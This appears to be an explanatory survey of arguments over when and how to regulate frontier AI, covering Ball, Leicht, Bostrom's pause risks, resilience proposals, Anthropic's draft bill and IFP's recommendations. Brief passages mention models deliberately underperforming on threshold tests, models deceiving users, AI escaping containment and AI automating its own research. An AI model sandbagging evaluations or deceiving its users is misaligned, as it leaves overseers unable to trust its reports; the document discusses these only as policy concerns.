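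Ball's other example was a technical problem, that the models of 2025 were poor at learning new skills on the job. Developers might solve this by letting models take in far more text at once, which would change little for regulators. Or they might let models update their own weights as they worked, in which case a model that passed a test before release could soon behave differently. Ball didn't want to commit to rules that suited only one of these futures. He also expected AGI to transform government itself, so he doubted it was wise to extend ageing institutions to govern it.

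The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that legislators could act slightly early, watch what happened and revise the rules each year, much as technology companies improve their products. The situation would never be stable enough for a perfect law, so legislators who waited for clarity might never act. Advocates of early rules can add that a catastrophe or a leak of model weights is irreversible, unlike a bad law, which a legislature can repeal.

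Those who favor waiting reply that rules persist too. Wiblin acknowledged that governments often pass rules and then fail to adjust them. His written summary of the interview also includes Ball's prediction that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator, use it to protect jobs, and then resist repeal. A law's effects could also outlive it, for example if it drove open developers out of business before anyone learned whether they were useful.

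Regulating too early and regulating too late can both have lasting effects, but they aren't equally bad. Decades of a clumsy licensing system would do harm, though people could still abolish it, whereas extinction is permanent. For smaller harms, the difference between the two errors is much less clear. Delay could also let the companies Ball worries about become rich enough to resist any later law.

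The lock-in argument counts against laws that restrict who may build AI or what form it may take, but hardly against laws that require disclosure. Ball agreed that governments could do "small things now". He backed SB 53, California's transparency law, partly because OpenAI's o1 had convinced him that AI was about to improve quickly. He also made an exception for well-understood threats. For instance, quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, so he thought governments were right to set standards in advance for what will replace it.

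### Ball's views since joining OpenAI

OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he would keep an independent public voice and that his team would be separate from OpenAI's lobbyists. He now has a financial interest in the dispute, but he made both his arguments for waiting before he took the job.

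By then he wanted faster action. In *What Should Be Done*, written shortly before he started at OpenAI, he called it a mistake to have dismissed catastrophic risk and warned that "we do not have much time". He wanted a federal transparency law and private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, to check whether companies followed their own safety plans. He objected to the administration's improvised licensing because not even the officials in charge knew how a company could get approval. The administration had also hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, then fired him within days.

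Ball still wants limits on what governments do. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 2026), he argued that a small but serious group of risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible. In October, he told a Harvard audience that he expected incidents to get worse and that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

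That prediction weakens his original case. In 2024 he had expected waiting to produce better-informed and better-tailored laws, which are hard to write in a crisis. But he changed his position as the evidence changed, as someone waiting in good faith should. His employer now argues for speed too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules on the handful of leading laboratories and wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". OpenAI also endorsed some California bills that it had declined to support, because of the recent jump in AI's abilities.

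### Rules aimed at the wrong object

In *A Moving Target*, policy researcher Anton Leicht gave a more practical reason to wait. He compared AI regulation to the British defences at Singapore, which were ready for a naval attack from the south when the Japanese came from the north. He was writing in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

Leicht's main example was the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first focused on finished AI systems in particular uses, but then general-purpose models became dominant. The drafters added thresholds for training computation, which the shift towards models like o1 soon made less useful. Officials had to make further adjustments through a code of practice. Leicht thought the same shift would have caused problems for SB 1047 if it had become law.

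He looked for signs that legislators might use to judge when the technology had settled, and found none he trusted. Computing power is a poor guide because companies can use the same chips for many kinds of AI. Economic effects are easier to observe, but they may appear too late if one advance suddenly makes AI much more capable.

Leicht also doubted laws that take effect only when AI reaches a set milestone, as Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues had proposed. Vague milestones leave companies unsure of their duties. With precise ones, a developer might train a model to score well, or make it do badly so that the rules never apply. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that had no effect for years.

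Advocates of early rules can reply that a threshold that misses a dangerous model leaves people no worse protected than having no law would, unless it gives them false confidence, though one that catches harmless models does more harm. Rules for whole companies would avoid some of this problem. Leicht himself opposed the ban on state laws because governments might need to act at any moment, and he supported transparency rules. His argument is against comprehensive regulation, which he thought nobody yet knew how to design.

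Leicht has since described the dangers in stronger terms, writing in *Locked Down* (2026) that frontier systems had visibly become disruptive and were "far outside anyone's control". That makes waiting for clearer harms harder to defend, but it doesn't identify which technical feature legislators should regulate.

### The cost of forgone benefits

Delaying a useful technology also harms people, though the victims are harder to identify. The investor Elad Gil made this argument in *AI Regulation* in 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. He thought AI could give anyone with a phone access to expert medical advice, and could translate the world's teaching materials and adapt them to each student. Regulation would probably slow this down, and people with few doctors or good schools would lose the most.

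Gil feared that regulation would also protect the largest companies, which can best afford to comply, and drive development overseas. He pointed to the pandemic, when regulators relaxed their rules and companies developed several vaccines in under a year. Those vaccines went through large clinical trials, however, so they are better evidence for faster testing than for less testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified several new reactor designs since the 1990s, and a reactor built to one of them began commercial operation in Georgia in 2023, so Gil was wrong to claim that the commission had approved none since the 1970s.

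The drawbacks of a rule depend on what it stops. Gil supported incident reporting, for example, and a law requiring it wouldn't keep a medical chatbot from anyone. Most of the benefits he described needed only 2023 models, so they are a weak argument against regulating later, more powerful ones. He also called himself a long-term "doomer" about AI and thought governments should regulate it once it posed an actual existential risk, but this leaves open how they would recognize the risk in time.

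Requiring approval before a model's release has clearer drawbacks. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball pointed out that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves them less time to do so. Delay also stops developers from learning how people use a model and improving its safeguards. He thought bad outcomes were more likely if only a few powerful groups could use the best AI.

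Advocates of early rules reply that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too, and that people won't use technology they don't trust, a point Lehane makes on OpenAI's behalf. Most benefits would also still arrive eventually, but too late for people who die waiting for a treatment. Those deaths are central to Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence.

### What a false alarm costs

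Warning of a disaster that doesn't happen can make later action harder. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, compared this to the boy who cried wolf. Advocates usually say that a disaster is possible but unlikely. Politicians may remember only the disaster after a few hurried meetings and news reports. Leicht's example was the warning that AI would help people create dangerous pathogens. Some officials thought the threat was more urgent than it was, and the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility when studies suggested that current models posed limited biological risk.

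Early laws also burden companies with paperwork immediately, while voters never see the future disasters that the laws prevent. Leicht thought this had helped opponents of SB 1047 to organise, and expected them to be more effective next time. He would have spent the first years building government institutes that study AI, which met far less resistance. He admitted that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents to warn people first.

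In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two ways that calling for an AI pause too early could backfire. If a government agrees to the pause, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If the government ignores the calls, the people who made them might lose credibility when no catastrophe follows.

A warning that an event has a 10% chance of happening isn't wrong if the event doesn't happen, though politicians may treat it as wrong. Staying silent could also damage experts' credibility, because those who privately expected a disaster would have trouble explaining their silence. Advocates can limit the damage by saying in advance what they expect to see and by when.

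Recent history suggests that the damage isn't permanent. Governments ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, yet more than a thousand employees of AI companies backed work on pacing in 2026. Amodei also came to ask for slower progress. Ball wrote in June that AI's progress, not rhetoric, had driven the administration's response. But he also recalled that a draft executive order had dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion" only seven months before. Earlier warnings had plainly failed to persuade its drafters and may even have put them off.

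### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists twelve more ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into the military if the pause exempted national security. Countries that had agreed to stop could cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the campaign itself could convince governments that AI was worth racing to build.

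Other failures would come from the politics. Legislators might pass poorly designed rules that slowed useful products without making anyone safer. Some campaigners might turn violent, or AI companies might unite defensively and sideline safety researchers. A recession could make people more hostile to one another. A government strong enough to enforce a pause might also become more authoritarian.

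A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. The pause might also never end, because on each planned launch date the people in charge could decide to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

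These dangers vary with who imposes the pause:

| Kind of pause | Main advantage | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company slows down alone | It needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | It can last longer | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, abuse of power, and a pause that lasts too long |
| Countries agree on a ban | Good verification could also cover military projects | A permanent ban and oppressive enforcement, or cheating if enforcement is weak |

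Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would pause large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. He accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, such as by attracting money to safety research.

Bostrom's list of the dangers of a pause gives no probabilities. Some of the dangers come from a pause that is too weak, such as one that drives work underground, and others from one that is too strong, such as one that becomes permanent. Someone could write an equally long list of the dangers of continuing at full speed. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he sees most value in a brief pause late in development, when researchers could test the system they were about to deploy. His list does give advocates of a pause a reason to decide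 in advance when it would start, who would check it and what would end it.

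## The case that regulation is aimed at the wrong problem

Some critics would object to rules on frontier developers even if the timing were right. Civil society groups want governments to deal first with harms that AI already causes. Two researchers associated with Princeton would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict models. Others fear that the rules would protect the largest companies from competition, or make the United States lose its lead over China.

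### Harms that AI already causes

When Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023, frontier models dominated the agenda. Civil society attendees, including the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, published a joint objection. They pointed to software that influences workers' pay, decides who receives benefits, and identifies people in schools and immigration systems. They said there was a decade of evidence of discrimination, privacy failures and other harms, and they wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws.

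This argument has an advantage over the case for frontier rules because it doesn't depend on forecasts. People have already been harmed, and regulators know how to tackle many of the problems. The groups also called this work "critical groundwork" for later risks, because a society that lacks the laws and institutions to handle current problems will be unprepared for later ones.

In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute dismissed the 2023 statement on extinction as "self-serving hype". Baker said such talk distracted regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", such as exploited labour and stolen data.

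The usual reply is that governments can do both. The summit group's demands support this. It called for independent testing at every stage of development, legal liability, and an end to companies assessing their own systems, and advocates of frontier rules want much the same. A legislature could also pass a law against discrimination by employers' software without passing one that requires tests for bioweapons knowledge, or the reverse, because the two laws would bind different people and need different inspectors.

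The two causes could still compete for attention. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of existential risk. This is good evidence that officials added a risk to their list, but not that they then did less about the others. Showing that would require finding bills on discrimination or privacy that stalled because legislators had turned to frontier AI.

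Talk of extinction seems too unpersuasive to draw much public attention away from other concerns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) likewise found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. Neither finding rules out competition for attention inside a legislature, where a few committee staff may handle every AI bill and a statement signed by famous scientists may have more influence.

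The trial also suggests that people who want frontier rules need allies who work on more familiar harms. They have some already, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which were among the organisations that asked the Senate for mandatory frontier standards in September 2026. But Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argued that much of the political left had decided to hate, mock and ignore AI, and so had ceded the debate about its larger effects to the right. People who think the technology barely works have little reason to support rules for a much more powerful version of it.

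### Resilience instead of limits on models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI as "normal" alongside electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. On their account, an AI model changes little until companies build products with it, organisations rearrange their work around those products, and regulators allow them. All of this takes time, however fast the models improve.

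Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who don't need approval to use a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and make a separate argument about misuse in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, other states can match the best models within months, and anyone can download open models that are only months behind. Restrictions on companies would therefore delay misuse by a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to control open models and online access to capable ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that they might go on to restrict what researchers publish.

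Critics who think regulation is aimed at the wrong problem would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When self-spreading programs called worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at installing fixes. Automated tools have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools for free too, but defenders still benefited, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

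For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend similar security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. To defend against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would work against an attacker who used a foreign model, or no AI at all.

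The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support, since Hugging Face's defences worked after the developer's had failed. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and a rural hospital would probably have done worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the work resilience requires. Congress would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of institutions would have to act, whereas a rule on frontier AI models has to bind only a handful of companies. If doubts about government competence are an objection to licensing AI models, they are at least as strong an objection to a plan to secure every hospital.

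Governments can regulate models and strengthen defenses at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare. A delay of a few months helps much more if people use it to fix software.

### What happens if AI does the research

The strongest challenge to the normal-technology view is that AI companies might automate their own research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI developers adopt their own tools at once, with little regulation to stop them, and could use the resulting systems to overcome the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for detecting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

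Kapoor's side has moved some way towards taking this seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They also concede that slowing change can provide valuable time. They still think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They think campaigners who focus on slowing AI make the same mistake as the industry's chief executives, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle.

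Their evidence about automated research comes from a small experiment. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and their colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and firmly rejected both.

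In a post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the researchers describe what went wrong. The agents proposed some impressive ideas and then dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. When automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half their budget for using AI models unspent. The researchers acknowledge that the study covered only two papers, that the reviewers knew AI had written them, and that the team's leaders were already known for doubting that AI would soon run its own research.

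They think such weaknesses could hold back the whole process because of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a research project a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project goes about nine times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of AI research consists of tasks with answers that a computer can check.

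METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is compatible with this, because it concerned well-specified tasks. Anthropic is less sure that the remaining obstacles will last. Its *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, and that AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready.

Resilience would also mean something different against AI that had far surpassed people. The AI Futures forecasters borrow a joke about computer security, that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but nothing will stop the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. They would rather make sure that an AI that capable never wants to attack. They accept that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might work indefinitely if AI remained limited. The two sides disagree over policy largely because their forecasts differ, and a government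 unsure which to believe has reason to pay for defences and to monitor what happens inside AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also classed catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues harmful goals of its own, as a "speculative" risk, because the true risk might be zero. The AI Futures forecasters answer that in early March 2020 some people thought it too speculative to predict a global pandemic from an outbreak that was still growing. They acknowledge that plenty of other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, but argue that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. This argument justifies modest precautions, but burdensome ones need some estimate of how likely the danger is.

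### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

In June 2026 Nick Gillespie of Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the new wave of AI regulation stupid and self-serving. He recalled that in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that a company of Facebook's size had the resources to comply with more rules, while a new company might struggle.

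David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, makes the same criticism of Anthropic. He accuses the company of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, by using fear of AI to win rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily follow them. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues for model testing and said that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

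Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the laws it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but blamed the cost of computing. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He thinks the public is better off with those rules, even though large chains probably find them easier to follow.

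The restaurant comparison is loose, since anyone with modest savings can open a café but almost nobody can train a frontier model. That difference helps Amodei's side, though, because a company that has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to give up over the added cost of an auditor.

In October 2026 Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill was much less strict than the regime Sacks had described. Hashim explains that outside evaluators would assess companies for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

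Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving it available. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, but not state laws on child safety. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model.

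The draft had some stronger parts, including provisions on company security and on AI that escapes containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim suspects Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it.

A leading company can profit from heavy rules that its rivals can't afford to follow, or from light rules that replace stricter ones. The draft is evidence against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic wants heavy rules. It fits the worry about light rules much better, and that kind of capture would also benefit OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's motives can't settle whether the draft is an example of capture, because a company may sincerely fear a technology and still prefer a law that suits it.

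The text of a law and how companies respond to it would be better evidence of whether it keeps competitors out. If a law exempts small developers, and complying with it costs little compared with training a model, it probably won't keep many out. If growing companies hold their spending just below the threshold, or sell themselves to larger rivals when they reach it, the law is probably deterring them. The number of frontier companies would be less useful evidence, because the price of computing could reduce it without any law.

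Rules that developers of open models can't follow are a separate problem. A duty to withdraw a model on request, for example, would exclude every developer that publishes its weights, since nobody can recall the copies. An exemption for small companies would not help a large developer of open models, even if it was the main competitor to the developers of closed ones.

### Whether rules would hand the lead to China

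Sacks also argued that a regulator would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints. This argument is strongest if advanced AI brings lasting military or economic power. A country that slowed down for safety could then have to live with AI built by a less careful rival, with less influence over how others use the technology.

The size of America's lead over China limits how long it can delay AI development without falling behind. In the summer of 2026, one forecasting group, AI Futures, estimated that American developers were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability. It thought that if the United States stopped entirely, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current gap because there would be no new American work to copy.

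Most of the rules in dispute would reduce this lead only slightly. A company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without slowing its research. A month's wait for approval would delay sales, and therefore some of the money for the next model, but researchers could keep working. Only pacing or a ban would give up the lead directly. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has sped up, each month of delay now loses more progress than it used to.

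AI Futures has several replies even for pacing. China might slow down too, because its leaders also want AI to be safe. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies can't yet keep out foreign government spies, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might soon steal it. A country that slowed its research while it improved security could end up further ahead. Pacing requires officials to measure Chinese progress accurately and lift the limits quickly, and governments often do both badly.

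By the same estimate, a slowdown in America alone could gain only about a year. AI Futures thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, but at least one other country would have to accept it. Each side would need to check that the other wasn't training models on hidden computers, and the equipment for checking remotely isn't ready. Without preparation, both might have to switch off most of their AI chips. Unused computing power would also accumulate, which adds to Bostrom's worry about an explosive advance once a pause ends.

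China already regulates AI, and Kahn notes that its rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are stricter than America's. Casper and his colleagues also counted more evidence-producing measures in China than in the United States. Sacks's picture of an unregulated rival is therefore too simple. But labelling generated content doesn't slow the training of a model, so these rules are little evidence of whether China would accept limits on frontier development.

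The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe these controls as a modest and fairly routine way to preserve a lead. They think the controls are much less effective at stopping the spread of dangerous abilities, since people can download open models or use the best closed ones online. If America's lead comes mainly from its supply of chips, taking some time for testing should not end it. If the lead comes from ideas that others can copy or steal, better security may protect it more than speed would.

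### Models, companies or uses

The remaining dispute is over what the law should target. Groups worried about discrimination tend to want rules on particular uses of AI, while many bills on frontier AI target models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly target large companies, and they are unusually critical of rules on uses.

Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, insurance, education and similar services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description might have needed one too. Such a law puts much of the burden on people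 who know little about how AI works, and may discourage them from using it. It would also do nothing about a model that deceives its users, who usually can't detect the deception.

This criticism applies to one broad definition. A narrower law could cover only software that makes the final decision about a job or a loan, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments may be reasonable for such software. Their proposal leaves out simpler, single-purpose systems, which cause many of the harms that worried the groups at the 2023 summit.

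If a law selects models by training computation, someone has to decide which computation counts. Developers restart failed training runs, use AI to generate training data, and may soon let models keep learning after release. Each state could count this computation differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay below the limit. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

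Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky project. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them large enough for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose internal failures can make a safe product risky overnight. Approving products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, which don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

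Their sample text would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Startups would be exempt, which partly answers Sacks. A covered company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, including those it was still training. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model became a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and say the same approach could support anything from disclosure to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

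A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and employment law, and it would be hard to hide in an industry with so few leading companies.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. If many cheap models could help people make biological weapons, supervising the few largest developers would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Both writers think that situation would amply justify massive spending to make critical infrastructure more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to start on that work now.

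## The case for preparing to regulate first and binding later

Governments could also start building the ability to regulate before they decide what to require of developers. Supporters of this middle position would avoid heavy rules today, but would hire experts, gather information and create legal powers so that officials could act fast later. They agree with Ball that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, but they think doing nothing until then would be a mistake because, as advocates of early rules argue, a regulator takes years to build.

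### What it is worth to be ready

An example with invented numbers shows how option value works. Suppose a rule would cost society 10 and prevent a harm of 100 that AI has a 20% chance of causing. Everyone will learn next year whether the danger is real.

A government that acts now pays 10 whatever happens. If it waits and can always pass the rule in time, it pays 10 only when the danger is real, so its expected cost is 2. The difference of 8 is the option value of waiting.

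But the harm may arrive before the rule does. If the danger is real and the chance of being late is q, the expected cost of waiting is:

0.2 × [10 × (1 − q) + 100 × q] = 2 + 18q

If the government has a 50% chance of being late, the expected loss from waiting is 11, slightly more than from acting now. The two losses are equal when that chance is about 44%.

Now suppose the government spends 1 on staff, information and legal powers, and this cuts the chance of being late from 50% to 10%. The total falls to 4.8, less than half the total for acting now. But if the preparation cut the chance only to 40%, the total would be 10.2, and the government would have done better to pass the rule straight away.

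The answer also changes with the other assumptions:

| What changes | Act now | Wait unprepared | Prepare, then act if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 11 | 4.8 |
| The harm would be 1,000, not 100 | 10 | 101 | 22.8 |
| A rule written now would work only half the time | 20 | 11 | 4.8 |
| The legislature always repeals a rule it turns out not to need | 3.6 | 11 | 4.8 |

In the last row, the assumed setup cost is 2 of the rule's total cost of 10, and repeal would save the other 8. If repeal is easy, acting now has the lowest cost, because the government can treat the rule as a trial. If unneeded rules always stay in force, acting now has the full cost of 10. On these numbers, acting now beats preparing only if the legislature is at least 81% likely to repeal an unneeded rule. People who want to prepare first therefore rely heavily on the claim that laws are hard to undo.

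The case for preparing first and binding later also depends on the harm being limited. If the harm is ten times larger, even a one-in-ten chance of acting too late makes acting now much better, provided that the early rule works.

### Capacity without heavy rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in detail for preparing first. They assume that AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to learn to provide it well.

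Winter and Bullock object to detailed rules now mainly because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers almost immediately made obsolete. They also expect rules to be hard to undo, as Ball does. They would not count on Congress to correct a mistake, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

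Winter and Bullock would start by supplementing transparency laws with confidential reports to a federal agency, because companies can't safely publish everything a regulator needs to know. The Biden administration proposed a rule of this kind, under which about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department roughly one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting worked, independent auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

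Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 gives special protection to staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of serious dangers even when nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model like Mythos without warning would probably have been legal.

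They would also let an agency define which models a law covers, so that it could update the definition. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of California's legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold without a new bill. But legislators had probably added the $100 million figure to reassure small companies, which would have less certainty if officials could change it.

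The other measures are mostly practical:

- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money.
- The government would set voluntary security standards for AI companies, and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts.
- Officials could call on a reserve corps of private-sector experts in an emergency.
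- Allied governments would share test results, and companies could exchange safety information without breaking antitrust law.
- Congress would override state AI laws only after settling the federal policy that would replace them.

Winter and Bullock call the plan radical because they think governments should spend almost without limit on it. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, the small chance that it helped would justify the money. If so much is at stake, the same reasoning might also justify delaying a model by a month, yet they treat slower innovation as the one serious harm to avoid. They answer that better AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would keep developing it anyway. They also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which is weak evidence about a technology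 they expect to be so unusual.

They take seriously the fear that officials would look for excuses to use new powers, so they leave out any large expansion of emergency powers. They thought the administration was already abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in negotiations over a defence contract. But this means their plan does much more to improve the government's information and staffing than its power to act. A government that followed the plan might learn earlier that a model was dangerous but still lack clear authority to stop it. The administration was in that position two months later, when it resorted to export controls against Anthropic.

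### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, applied similar reasoning in its response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI company employees. The institute found good evidence that AI was doing a growing share of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It recommended preparing anyway, partly because a government caught by surprise might give in to public anger and take a crude step such as banning new data centres.

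IFP set five conditions for any measure taken now. The measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and not noticeably slow the spread of existing AI. It should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, in case the danger never appears. It should not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

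| Area | Recommendations | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 2 | Companies publish data on automated research; Congress requires risk plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| Government expertise | 3 | More money and independence for CAISI, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Planning | 1 | CAISI writes guidelines on when automated research becomes too risky |
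| Verification | 6 | A consortium with industry, test hardware, prizes, a demonstration data centre, research programmes, monitoring of foreign computing |
| Resilience | 2 | Repair of software flaws, DNA screening, disease surveillance, stockpiles |
| America's lead | 7 | Tighter chip controls, protection for model weights, more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Shared guidelines and verification work with China and other countries |

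CAISI would get at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184. The centre would have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and could place staff inside AI companies. IFP calls this a minimum and thinks managing a response to fully automated research would take much more.

The guidelines would turn pacing into a conditional plan. Officials and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If a company crossed one of those lines, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into serving customers, developing new applications, safety research or resilience. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. But IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines, and crossing a line would only lead officials to consider acting and would not require them to act.

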